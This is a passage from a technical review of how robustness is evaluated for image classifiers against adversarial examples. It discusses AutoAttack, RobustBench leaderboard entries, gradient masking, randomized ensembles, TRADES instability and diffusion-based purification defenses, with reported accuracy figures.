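To stop Square Attack as well, Boytsov and colleagues trained three such networks and picked one at random for each prediction or gradient request. Square Attack decides whether to keep a change by comparing scores before and after it, and the random choice makes that comparison unreliable. Suppose the correct class leads by 2.0 points on the first network and by 2.6 on the second, and a change reduces both leads by 0.1. If the first network scores the old image and the second scores the new one, the lead seems to grow from 2.0 to 2.5, and the attack rejects a useful change. For the same reason, it can just as easily keep a useless one.

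The separate effects of the front end and the random choice are easiest to see with the undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Clean | Standard PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

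The front end stops PGD and the random choice stops Square Attack, but only the combination stops both. Each figure comes from 500 images, which gives a margin of error of up to about five points at 99% confidence.

The largest gap came from combining the random choice and the front ends with classifiers trained at 2/255. This ensemble scored 94.4% on clean images and 90.8% under AutoAttack, but only 18.2% under the transfer attack. The attack gap is at least about 73 points, since a better adaptive attack might lower the 18.2% further. Boytsov and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which averages the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation), and added Square Attack, which that version omits.

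Randomness alone is not enough to defeat AutoAttack. As a control, Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles from three adversarially trained networks with quite different designs and no front ends. Standard PGD overestimated the ensembles' robustness, leaving them with 64% to 67% accuracy. AutoAttack left them with 29% to 47%, slightly less than the networks' average accuracy when PGD attacked each one separately.

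RobustBench's rules exclude randomized ensembles, so the 90.8% could never have appeared on the leaderboard. The result still matters for the many researchers who run AutoAttack on their own models. When AutoAttack detects a randomized model, it prints a warning and suggests its randomized version, whose attacks all rely on gradients. Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss. A model can also be randomized by accident. If a developer leaves a network in training mode, its dropout layers keep switching off random units during the evaluation.

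### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Boytsov and colleagues chose an odd training recipe. TRADES, by contrast, is one of the most common forms of adversarial training, and Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it sometimes produces masked gradients by itself. TRADES trains the network to label clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for clean and perturbed versions of the same image. For each image it minimises

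$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. A ten-step PGD attack searches for the perturbation that pushes these two sets furthest apart. β sets the weight of robustness relative to clean accuracy.

Li, Liang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images. The table shows two of these runs.

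| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who compared these runs with PGD would choose the unstable one, because it is more accurate both on clean images and under PGD, even though its real robustness is at most about half that of the other. Developers commonly use PGD to choose between versions of a network during development, and this favours runs with masked gradients even when nobody intends to deceive.

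AutoAttack detects the problem, mostly because it includes Square Attack, but the 10.42% may still be too high. Square Attack alone was four points weaker than the full suite on the regular run, yet it is the strongest single attack on the unstable run. When a suite relies mostly on what is normally its weakest attack, attacks better suited to that network would probably find more adversarial examples.

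How often this happens depends on the settings. Li, Liang and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Instability was more common with smaller batches and higher learning rates. At β = 3, all ten runs were unstable with a batch size of 128, and none were with 512. On CIFAR-10, only one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none were at higher values, so the problem seems to grow with the number of classes. Lowering the learning rate during training did not remove the instability. With that schedule and β = 1, all three runs were unstable, and average accuracy was 28.8% under PGD but 4.8% under AutoAttack.

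The researchers blame the way TRADES compares the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The attack searches for perturbations that separate the two sets of probabilities, training pushes them back together, and the network can satisfy the training objective by making the search fail. In some unstable epochs, it classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones, much as the FGSM-trained network had. But TRADES networks developed a rugged loss surface instead of learning to recognise a fixed pattern, and successive attack steps pointed in inconsistent directions.

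Some runs recovered on their own after one difficult batch caused a large change in the weights. Li, Liang and colleagues imitated this by monitoring how well the attack converged and adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever convergence got worse. On seeds that had been unstable, the noise cut the average difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5, about the same as in regular runs, and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%.

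### Which networks leave room for a gap

The undefended classifier behind Boytsov's front end has adversarial examples for nearly every image, so hiding them from AutoAttack can create a very large gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and accuracy under a transfer attack. A more robust classifier has fewer to hide. When Boytsov and colleagues raised the training budget of the classifiers in their ensemble from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255, the gap shrank from 72.6 points to 53.4 and then 35.0. The gap can therefore be largest when a classifier has high clean accuracy but little real robustness.

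For a defense to beat a fixed suite without being robust, something must also keep the attacks from finding the adversarial examples that remain. Preprocessing layers can scramble the gradient, random choices can confuse an attack that compares scores, and training on a weak or ill-suited attack can make the loss surface rugged. A plain adversarially trained network's defense lies entirely in its weights, with no extra component at test time, so Tramèr's team saw little need for adaptive attacks on such networks.

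The training objective does not prevent a network from learning to mislead seven-step PGD, as the FGSM-trained networks learned to mislead one step. This is harder, though, because PGD computes a new gradient after every step, so the network would have to mislead it all along the path. Croce and Hein's measurements suggest that this rarely happens. On Madry and colleagues' network, APGD with cross-entropy left 44.75% accuracy, targeted APGD 44.28%, FAB 44.75% and all four attacks together 44.04%. The three gradient attacks search in different ways, but their results are within half a point of each other. Square Attack is about nine points weaker, as expected when gradients are useful. By contrast, on the Wang and Zhang network in the earlier table, APGD with cross-entropy left 69.62%, targeted APGD 29.73% and FAB 29.10%.

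Agreement between attacks does not prove that a defense is robust, but exact solvers can compute the true robust accuracy of very small networks. Wong and colleagues used one on a small MNIST network trained with PGD, at a budget of 0.1. The network's accuracy was 97.66% under the PGD attack and 96.7% according to the solver, so PGD overestimated its robustness by about one point. For a network trained with FGSM from random starting points, the gap was 0.7 points. The solver could not finish in a reasonable time at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, and they could not use it on any data set larger than MNIST.

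The best evidence for CIFAR-10 networks is that adversarial training has withstood years of attempts to break it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, while adaptive attacks have broken most other defenses. The same paper notes that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, lowers clean accuracy and does not carry over to other threat models. These drawbacks give developers a reason to keep looking for defenses that need less compute. Defenses that need little compute and have high clean accuracy leave the most room for a gap between the score on a fixed suite and actual robustness.

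## Whether the defenses on RobustBench have overfitted AutoAttack

The claim that RobustBench's defenses have overfitted AutoAttack has three parts: developers choose defenses by their AutoAttack score, choosing this way can raise the score without raising robustness, and this has happened among the ranked entries. Boytsov and colleagues' experiments show that the second part is true. AutoAttack overstated the robustness of one of their networks by at least 25.8 points, and that network would satisfy RobustBench's rules, although its entry would carry a warning flag. Judging the other two parts requires evidence about how developers work and how well the ranked entries withstand stronger attacks.

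### How developers use the score

According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack already dominated both RobustBench's rankings and most recent evaluations of robustness. Developers risk overfitting the suite when they run it on many variants of a defense and keep the one that scores best, whereas reporting the score at the end of a project does no harm.

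At least two teams have worked roughly this way. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes running AutoAttack's two APGD attacks during development, because they caused most of the loss in accuracy, and all four attacks for fuller checks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten settings of its network under AutoAttack's version for randomized models. Its default is the setting with the highest score, 76.63%. The other nine scored between 0.02% and 69.56%.

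Both defenses use randomness, so RobustBench would not list them, and they don't show how the developers of ranked entries work. The compute needed for a full AutoAttack run discourages developers from scoring every variant. But *Ensemble everything everywhere* used only 128 test images for quick checks, which takes about an eightieth of the compute of a run on all 10,000. It seems safe to assume that some developers of ranked entries choose variants this way too.

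### What AutoAttack did to earlier claims

Croce and Hein's first test of AutoAttack gives a baseline because the defenses it covered were developed without the suite. They collected more than 50 models from 35 papers at recent conferences. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of the 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. Across the 46 models in their main table, the median drop was about 4 points. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a much more compute-intensive version of PGD, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

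The cuts also changed the networks' ranking. The next table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks with the highest claimed robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, along with Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for comparison. Ranks are out of the 25 networks Croce and Hein tested at that budget.

| Network | Claimed | AutoAttack | Rank by claim | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
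| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Carmon et al., 2019 | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang, 2019 | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| Madry et al., 2018 | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

Three of the top four claims were too high by 24 to 40 points, and all three networks were less robust than Madry's. They mainly resisted attacks that used the cross-entropy loss, as most attacks did at the time. Zhang and Xu's network kept 71.40% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 37.54% under targeted APGD. So researchers had already fitted some defenses to one standard attack, or had at least published the defenses on which that attack happened to fail. The same could in principle happen with AutoAttack's four attacks.

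AutoAttack came much closer to the true robust accuracy where Croce and Hein could check it. The most robust MNIST network in their test was certified to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

### The leaders from 2020 to 2026

Stored copies of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity ranking show how the top entry has changed. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation had found at the time.

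| List | Network | Added training images | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| After 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| April 2026 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

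The first row comes from RobustBench's early list, the second from Croce and colleagues, and the third from an older copy of the table that Nicholas Carlini pasted into a test question for language models. The network that led in April 2026 dates from 2024, and the third-place entry comes from the same paper. RobustBench doesn't flag the leading network's evaluation as unreliable.

In these copies of the leaderboard, the top score rose by almost 8 points. The gains came with more training images and larger networks, not with an added component that could hide gradients at test time. They also required a lot of computation. Habibi and colleagues estimate that the largest adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

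For the leaders, the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure differ by a few hundredths of a point at most. This small gap is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks. The lower figures in the 2020 and 2021 rows came from the networks' own developers, who had combined AutoAttack with the MultiTargeted attack. MultiTargeted pushes the image toward each wrong class in turn, much as AutoAttack's targeted APGD does, so the two are likely to miss some of the same adversarial examples.

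When the two columns are equal, it may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger evaluation. The leader of the CIFAR-100 ranking, a 2023 network, is a better example because it was also tested with MALT, an attack that other researchers published in 2024. According to RobustBench, MALT lowered the network's accuracy from 42.67% under AutoAttack to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

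### A rival ensemble on 45 defenses

A broader test needs an attack that the developers of the ranked defenses could not have tuned against. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) builds one with a procedure called AutoAE, which draws on a pool of 11 attacks, including APGD with both of its losses, FAB and MultiTargeted. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the combination of attack and step count that breaks the most additional images per step.

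Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 images in 50 steps and attack B breaks 45 in 100 steps. AutoAE picks A first because it breaks 0.8 images per step, against B's 0.45. If B would then break 9 of the remaining images in 100 steps and attack C would break 6 in 50 steps, AutoAE picks C next, because its rate is 0.12 against B's 0.09. The procedure stops when no attack would break any more images or when the ensemble would exceed 1,000 steps.

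Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for L-infinity and one for L2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two fairly weak networks that ranked 49th and 14th on their respective lists. They then ran the ensembles unchanged on 45 leading defenses from the January 2022 version of RobustBench. For 29 of these defenses, they found a lower robust accuracy than any earlier evaluation had. The table shows how many percentage points AutoAE's robust accuracy was below AutoAttack's.

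| Ranking | Defenses | Smallest difference | Median | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 5 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

The count of 29 makes AutoAttack look worse than the sizes of the differences do. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, the median difference of 0.06 points is about six images out of 10,000. If the four rankings used AutoAE's figures instead of AutoAttack's, only two pairs of neighbouring defenses would swap places, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet.

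The 3.28-point difference under L2 is odd. It occurs on a plain adversarially trained network by Rice and colleagues, while AutoAE and AutoAttack differ by at most 0.1 points on the other 14 L2 defenses. When Croce and Hein tested the same network, AutoAttack's three gradient attacks gave results within a point of each other, which usually suggests that stronger attacks would find little more. AutoAE's L2 ensemble also consists of gradient attacks of the same kind. The result needs an independent rerun before it is given much weight.

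The ImageNet gaps are larger, but they can hardly come from tuning against AutoAttack, because these five networks date from 2019 and 2020. The gaps may arise partly because AutoAttack targets only the nine highest-scoring of the 999 wrong classes. That cannot fully explain them, since AutoAttack also targets only nine of the 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100, where the gaps are tiny.

If defenses have been tuned against AutoAttack, Liu and colleagues' results should show larger gaps between AutoAttack and AutoAE for newer defenses. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses under L-infinity, five come from conferences whose deadlines fell before August 2020, when AutoAttack took its present form. Their robust accuracy is on average 0.08 points lower under AutoAE than under AutoAttack. The average gap is also 0.08 points for the other 15, which appeared from October 2020 on, and a single network accounts for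 more than a third of it.

So there is no sign of growing gaps among the leading defenses up to early 2022. But five older defenses are a small sample, and all 20 ranked highly under AutoAttack, which leaves out lower-ranked defenses. The more recent test by Scionis and colleagues is consistent with the lack of growth, since their largest combination of attacks did slightly worse than AutoAttack under L-infinity.

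Both studies rely on gradient attacks, so they could show that a defense has adapted to the particular losses and step sizes in AutoAttack, but not that it hides its gradients from all gradient attacks. Detecting that requires an adaptive attack or at least a strong black-box one.

### Entries with larger gaps

The oldest example of a large gap is the network by Xiao and colleagues, which uses k-winners-take-all layers. These layers keep their k largest values and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.1, the result is 5, 0, 3.1 and 0. The output jumps whenever the set of k largest values changes. The gradient describes only how the output changes between jumps, so it gives the attacker no information about the jumps themselves.

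Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and extra Square Attack restarts by Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40%, but Tramèr's team had already reduced it to zero with an adaptive attack. AutoAttack therefore overstated the network's robustness by 18.5 points. The defense was developed without AutoAttack, so overfitting to the suite does not explain this gap.

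This network triggered AutoAttack's warning flag, and in 2021 it was the only ranked entry with one. A later flagged entry, the 2021 defense by Kang and colleagues, passes the image through a neural differential equation. Habibi and colleagues describe the idea as pulling slightly different inputs toward the same stable state.

Kang's network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it 4.7 points above the leader on the 2021 list. A further attack lowered its score to 64.20%, below that list's top three. AutoAttack was already the standard when this defense appeared, so its developers could have tuned it against the suite, but the 7-point drop doesn't show that they did.

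The clearest case for overfitting is MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also makes the operation's output constant near the average, so the gradient there is zero. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, which computes gradients using a smooth substitute for the operation. The table compares two MeanSparse entries from RobustBench with the networks they were built on.

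| Data set | Original network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Under BPDA, both MeanSparse networks scored slightly lower than the originals. The comparison is fair to MeanSparse because the original networks lack its operation, so BPDA would have nothing to bypass in them, and AutoAttack already runs APGD on them.

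MeanSparse gained points on the leaderboard without becoming more robust, as we would expect if it had overfitted AutoAttack. This holds whether its developers tuned it on AutoAttack scores or simply didn't test it on other attacks. Ranking by best known accuracy kept MeanSparse out of first place, but only because someone ran the extra attack.

RobustBench did not flag the CIFAR-10 entry, probably because the flag relies on Square Attack. On an ordinary adversarially trained network such as Madry's, Square Attack is about nine points weaker than the gradient attacks. Masking can therefore weaken the gradient attacks by a few points before Square Attack finds many images that they missed. The flag works best for defenses that block gradients almost completely, and it can easily miss a gap of 2 points.

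RobustBench's maintainers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and the entries with large gaps between the two results support that view. k-winners-take-all, Kang's differential equation defense and MeanSparse all change how the network computes its answer, and researchers had to go beyond the standard suite to find the true robust accuracy of each. No comparable gap has turned up on CIFAR-10 among plain adversarially trained networks under L-infinity, which make up the top of the ranking.

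### Newer defenses that the leaderboard excludes

*Ensemble everything everywhere* shows what can happen when developers rely on AutoAttack to test a defense it doesn't suit. The defense feeds the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate layers. For the final tests, the team ran AutoAttack's version for randomized models on 128 images and compared the results with RobustBench's entries. To keep the comparison fair, they had not tuned the defense against these attacks, but this could not help much because the randomized version relies on the same kind of gradient attack they had used during development.

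*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) found that the defense's randomness and its method of combining predictions cause severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive techniques lowered the defense's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, at the usual budget of 8/255.

The report merges the work of two teams that had tested the defense separately. Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, co-wrote it. An earlier version by one of the teams overstated the attack's success because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack.

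Sampling error cannot explain these drops. With 128 images, a score near 62% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, but the CIFAR-10 score fell by 51 points.

Habibi and colleagues' defense from 2026 suggests that developers still treat AutoAttack as the main test, though not always the only one. A single paper cannot stand for a whole year's defenses. Their network replaces ordinary units with coupled oscillators that influence their neighbours, and the team trains it without any adversarial examples. It starts each prediction from a random state, which is why they used AutoAttack's randomized version and reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also ran several other attacks:

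| Attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, randomized version | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 5 restarts | 76.10% |
| Transfer from a separate ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The transfer attack reduced accuracy 6 points further than AutoAttack, so the headline figure is at least 6 points too high. Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack, as expected if the gradients were useful.

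The transfer attack weakens that argument. Like Square Attack, it uses no gradients from the defended network, yet it beat every attack that does. Croce and colleagues introduced their flag because of this kind of symptom, but the flag depends only on Square Attack's results, so the transfer attack's success would not trigger it.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack's figure is not a worst case and may fall further under stronger adaptive attacks. Their main comparison still uses AutoAttack scores, which put their network 5.34 points above the best earlier randomized defense's 71.29%. Under the transfer attack, their network scores 70.59%, which is below the earlier defense's AutoAttack score. But their comparison doesn't include the same transfer attack on the earlier defense, so these results don't show which of the two is more robust.

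## Randomized, test-time and detection defenses

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from RobustBench, including randomized ones, and give a reason for each exclusion. Habibi and colleagues' network is ineligible because it starts every prediction from a random state.

### The three exclusions

The rule against zero gradients excludes defenses such as rounding layers. Gradient attacks fail on these, and attacks that use only the model's outputs are weaker. An evaluator can replace the layer with a smooth substitute, as in BPDA, but Croce and colleagues doubt that this can become a standard procedure. They knew of no competitive defense that relied on zero gradients alone, which suggests that the rule excludes few strong defenses.

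Randomized classifiers make gradients noisy, which weakens both white-box and black-box attacks. Attackers usually respond by averaging over many runs, but that isn't always enough. The predicted label can also differ between runs on the same image, so robust accuracy needs a different definition.

Some defenses run an optimisation for each input, adjusting the image or the network before classifying the image. An attacker has to compute gradients through every step of that optimisation. This is difficult or takes a great deal of computation, and it usually requires a loss function written for that specific defense.

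In Croce and colleagues' experience, defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with certificates. They chose reliable scores over accepting every defense. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard evaluation. In practice the bias favours adversarial training, which the leading entries use.

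### Scoring a classifier that changes its answer

Suppose an attacker has perturbed three images, and a randomized classifier mislabels them on 5%, 30% and 70% of its runs, respectively. The classifier's robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator combines the runs. The table gives the average share of correct runs, the chance that all 11 runs are correct, and the chance that a majority of the 11 are correct.

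| Image | Average | All 11 runs correct | Majority of 11 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled on 5% of runs | 95% | 57% | 100% |
| Mislabelled on 30% of runs | 70% | 2% | 92% |
| Mislabelled on 70% of runs | 30% | 0% | 8% |
| Robust accuracy | 65% | 20% | 67% |

Many evaluations run the classifier just once on each attacked image. The expected score still equals the average, 65%, and a large test set smooths out the extra noise. But an average doesn't show how the failures are spread across images. A score of 60% can mean that every image fails on 40% of runs, or that 40% of the images always fail. A majority vote over many runs would nearly always correct the first kind of failure but can't correct the second.

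The right score for a randomized defense depends on whether attackers can try again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that evaluating with a single run understates the risk from someone who resubmits the same image. They count an attack as successful if any of N runs gives a wrong label, typically with N = 10 to model a login system that blocks the attacker after ten attempts. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, note that a spammer can resend a message without limit, so a defense that answers from one run is safe only if it almost never fails. They recommend that such defenses take a majority vote over several runs when deployed, and that evaluators score that vote.

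### Expectation over transformation

To attack a randomized classifier, evaluators usually replace the gradient with an average over random draws. Researchers call this expectation over transformation, or EOT. With θ for the random choices the defense makes on one draw, and m for the number of draws, one round of PGD becomes

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla L_{\theta_j}(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

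Suppose four draws give gradients of +3, −1, −1 and +2 for one colour value. The average is +0.75, so the attacker raises the value. With a single draw, the attacker would move it the wrong way half the time. Averaging takes more computation, since 200 steps with 20 draws each need 4,000 gradients per image. AutoAttack's version for randomized models uses the same averaging, but it did not expose the weakness of Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble.

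Many published defenses didn't have enough randomness to need EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) took five randomized defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT and attacked them again with one random draw per step. They used more steps or smaller ones, but no more gradients in total than the original attacks. The new attacks succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. For one defense, 200 gradients per image were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. A long attack with small steps already averages over the randomness because each step uses a new draw.

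All five defenses had already failed, so the result doesn't show that a plain attack would break every randomized defense. Gao and colleagues say that EOT helps once a defense is random enough. One such defense, BaRT, applies transformations from a set of 25 and randomizes their settings. It took other researchers three years to break it.

Gao and colleagues use a toy task to show a different problem, which comes from adding more randomness. The numbers in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defense adds a random amount, averaging 1, to each number. The next table shows the results of their formulas when the attacker can move each number by 0.5 and the defense's random amount has a standard deviation of 1.

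| Classifier | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random amount added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Same, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Same, majority of many runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the defense seems to help. Retraining the classifier on the altered numbers and taking a vote restores the lost accuracy but removes the gain. In this example, the defense never raises the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack, and without the vote it lowers that share. Gao and colleagues also found that robustness dropped on real images when they fine-tuned a classifier on images transformed by the defense.

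### Diffusion purification

The most prominent randomized defense of recent years cleans the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. A purifier adds noise to the incoming image and has the diffusion model remove it again:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;z$$

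Here z is random noise and α sets how much of the image remains. In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, α is about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 of the 255 colour steps, five times the attacker's budget. The noise should hide the perturbation but leave the cat recognisable, and denoising should then restore the details. The classifier needs no adversarial training.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the first purifier to use both the forward and reverse diffusion processes. The paper reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack up to 5.44 points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet.

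The original DiffPure evaluation needed gradients through dozens of denoising steps. Storing every intermediate result takes more memory than a graphics processor has, so the evaluation used the adjoint method, which recomputes the path backwards with a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that solver errors had made the attack too weak. In their attack, they removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the computation fitted in memory and they could differentiate it directly. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure with a medium-sized classifier (WideResNet-28-10) scored 74.38% with adjoint gradients but 46.84% with the new ones. *DiffAttack* (2023) brought DiffPure to 46.88% with a separate attack.

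Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack is much weaker than PGD with EOT against purifiers. The next table tracks evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The rows from Lee and Kim and from Kassis and colleagues use the same larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. The original figure and the fourth row come from *ADBM* (2024).

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 71.29% |
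| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | 66.06% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with EOT | 51.13% |
| ADBM, PGD with more steps and draws, full gradients | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack with exact gradients, majority of 10 runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, same attack, all 10 runs correct | 17.19% |

Much of the drop to the last figure comes from stricter scoring. When Kassis and colleagues scored a single run with their exact gradients, DiffPure still had 48.05%. The majority score is the fairest to the defense, and it is still far below the 66% or so that the best adversarially trained networks of the same design scored in Lee and Kim's comparison. With 256 test images, the 39.45% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, which doesn't change the conclusion.

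Lee and Kim recommended computing the full gradient wherever memory allows. Kassis and colleagues then found errors in earlier code for doing this. One widely used library rounded the time steps, so the gradient pass could run the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. Some teams had also used too few random draws. With the errors fixed, the *DiffHammer* attack lowered DiffPure's score for ten correct runs from 22.66% to 10.16%.

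The largest error concerned MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy. The attacker's gradient has to pass through the guidance, which is itself a gradient, and standard software doesn't differentiate through gradients by default. The original attack therefore lacked a meaningful gradient. When the attack differentiated through the guidance, the majority score was 25.78%, and 2.73% of images withstood the attack in every run.

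A weak attack can also lead developers to prefer the worse design. Lee and Kim tested three versions of GDMP, a purifier that can steer denoising toward the input image. Two versions steered using different measures of similarity, and the third used no steering.

| Steering | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
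| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, so a developer would choose the one with the highest clean accuracy, even though that version has almost no robustness. BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this is nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression but far from true of diffusion models, which change even clean images substantially.

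Kassis and colleagues argue that the developers of purification defenses wrongly expected the diffusion model to return a natural image whatever the input. The model is a neural network too, and an attacker with exact gradients can steer it toward images that the classifier gets wrong. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a related conclusion. When the attacker knew the random noise in advance, the purifiers failed to remove the perturbations, so their apparent robustness had come mainly from the randomness.

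Kassis and colleagues brought purifiers' scores close to 0%, even under a majority vote, with an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together. The attack keeps the perceived difference within a limit but can change pixels by more than 8/255, so it doesn't lower the scores in the table. It also defeated a purifier placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers scored 0.0% under the same attack. It also reports that its own purifier held up much better, but another team needs to test that claim.

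### What optimising at test time adds

Diffusion purification is an adaptive test-time defense, meaning that it adjusts the image or the network to each input. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine such defenses and also measured the static model for each, which is the same classifier without the test-time step. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for Chen and colleagues' defense, which was tested at 2/255.

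| Defense | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model alone | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra et al. | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Wu et al. | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Mao et al. | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Kang et al. | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hwang et al. | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Yoon et al. | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Qian et al. | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
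| Chen et al. | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Shi et al. | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

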